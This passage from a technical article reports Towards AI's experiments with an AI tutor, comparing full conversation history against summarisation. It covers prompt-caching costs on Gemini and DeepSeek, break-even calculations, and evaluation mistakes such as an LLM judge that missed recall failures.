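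The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because the Gemini comparisons used three conversation templates and only one or two trials. According to AI Engineer's write-up of the workshop, the response times were also not fully comparable, and reused filler messages may have affected the DeepSeek memory test. Still, full history performed better on both models, and the gap in memory is large. The way providers charge also clearly explains the difference in cost.

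### Why a summary can cost more than the history

With prompt caching, a provider reuses its earlier processing of unchanged text and charges less for it. Gemini's discount is about 90 per cent, and DeepSeek's is 98 per cent. The text has to match from the beginning, so the discount stops at the first change. A summary replaces old text with new text, which the provider has to process at full price.

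The compacting version of the tutor sent about 41 per cent fewer tokens to Gemini but cost twice as much, because it lost much of the discount and had to look up documents again after deleting them. With full history, about 87 per cent of the input qualified for the discount and was billed at a tenth of the price, so 100 input tokens cost as much as 22 at full price.

A simple illustrative example shows when a summary pays for itself. It counts cost in full-price input tokens, with cached input at a tenth of the price and output at five times the price. Suppose a conversation has a cached history of 40,000 tokens. Keeping it costs 4,000 units a turn. Replacing it with an 8,000-token summary costs 52,000 units on the first turn:

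- 4,000 for the model to read the cached history
- 40,000 to write the summary
- 8,000 to process the summary as new input.

After that, the summary is cached too and costs 800 units a turn. The first turn costs 48,000 units more than keeping the history, but each later turn saves 3,200, so the summary breaks even after 15 further turns, when both approaches have cost 64,000 units. These figures leave out new messages, which would add about the same cost either way.

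The example also assumes that the summarising model can read the history from the cache, which Towards AI's first summariser could almost never do. Without the cache, reading the history would cost 40,000 units instead of 4,000, and the summary would need 27 further turns to recover its cost. The Gemini sessions lasted only 11 to 13 turns, and the tutor often summarised more than once.

Bouchard says that with DeepSeek's discount, a summary has to be more than 50 times shorter than the history to break even. That is true only for the next request, and only if the cost of writing the summary is left out. Over a long conversation, a much longer summary can still save money, as the example shows.

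### What Towards AI changed

The team found a cheaper way to keep the history short. They limit the length of each tool result before adding it to the conversation and do not change it afterwards, so the cache keeps working. In a test on DeepSeek, this cut costs by 38 per cent without affecting memory. Bouchard reports a drop from $0.189 to $0.117 per turn, but these figures are about 30 times DeepSeek's cost per turn in the other tests. The sessions averaged about 28 turns, so the figures are probably costs per session, which would not change the percentage.

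Switching models saved far more. For about 10,000 turns a day, Bouchard estimates a monthly bill of $34,000 on Gemini and $1,900 on DeepSeek. The tutor now uses DeepSeek, keeps the full history and limits tool results. Bouchard says it summarises only above 800,000 tokens, while AI Engineer's write-up still gives the threshold as 30,000. His article includes findings from after the workshop, so the higher number is probably newer. Because the longest student sessions reach about 287,000 tokens, the tutor almost never summarises now. He acknowledges that the new threshold is untested in practice.

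Bouchard still recommends compaction when there is a specific reason for it, such as price. By applying different rates to recorded conversations, the team estimated that full history stops being cheaper than compaction once cached input costs more than about $0.55 per million tokens. The result also depends on the length of the conversation. At $0.50, full history was cheaper over 22 turns but more expensive over 36.

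Another reason is lack of space, because the local models the team ran could take in only 32,000 tokens, fewer than one of the longer lessons contains. They retained between 27 and 40 per cent of the facts, whichever method was used. RAG worked much better for questions about documents, and the local models answered all of them correctly when given only the relevant passages.

### Evaluations that missed the problem

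Towards AI had not followed its own advice about evaluation. The team had chosen the tutor's original settings because they looked sensible, and students were using them before anyone compared them with keeping everything.

A general quality check would not have caught the problem. In the first round of tests, a model acting as judge rated 97 to 99 per cent of the compacting tutor's answers as good, although the tutor recalled only 58 per cent of the facts. The judge approved every answer in which the tutor failed to recall what the student had said. The replies were clear and on topic, and the judge had no way to detect what was missing. This is the best evidence for Bouchard's advice, but it also means that an evaluation has to test for the specific error a system might make.

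In the Towards AI team's tests, models at first seemed to lose facts in the middle of conversations longer than 200,000 tokens, but a 300-token limit on answers was cutting them off before they reached the fact. Towards AI's results page, also called *Context Engineering in 2026* (2026), reports that recall of distinctive facts was about 95 per cent up to 800,000 tokens after the team removed the limit. Recall was worse for facts that were easy to confuse, such as one number among many similar ones.

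The other mistake was in a test of a tool that let the tutor browse course files. The test counted only lessons found through the main search, so turning the tool off seemed to raise the share of questions for which the tutor found the right lesson from 50 to 96 per cent. Once the team also counted lessons found by browsing, the tutor scored 100 per cent with the tool and 96 per cent without it. The tutor had used the tool on about 89 per cent of turns for very little benefit, so the team switched it off.
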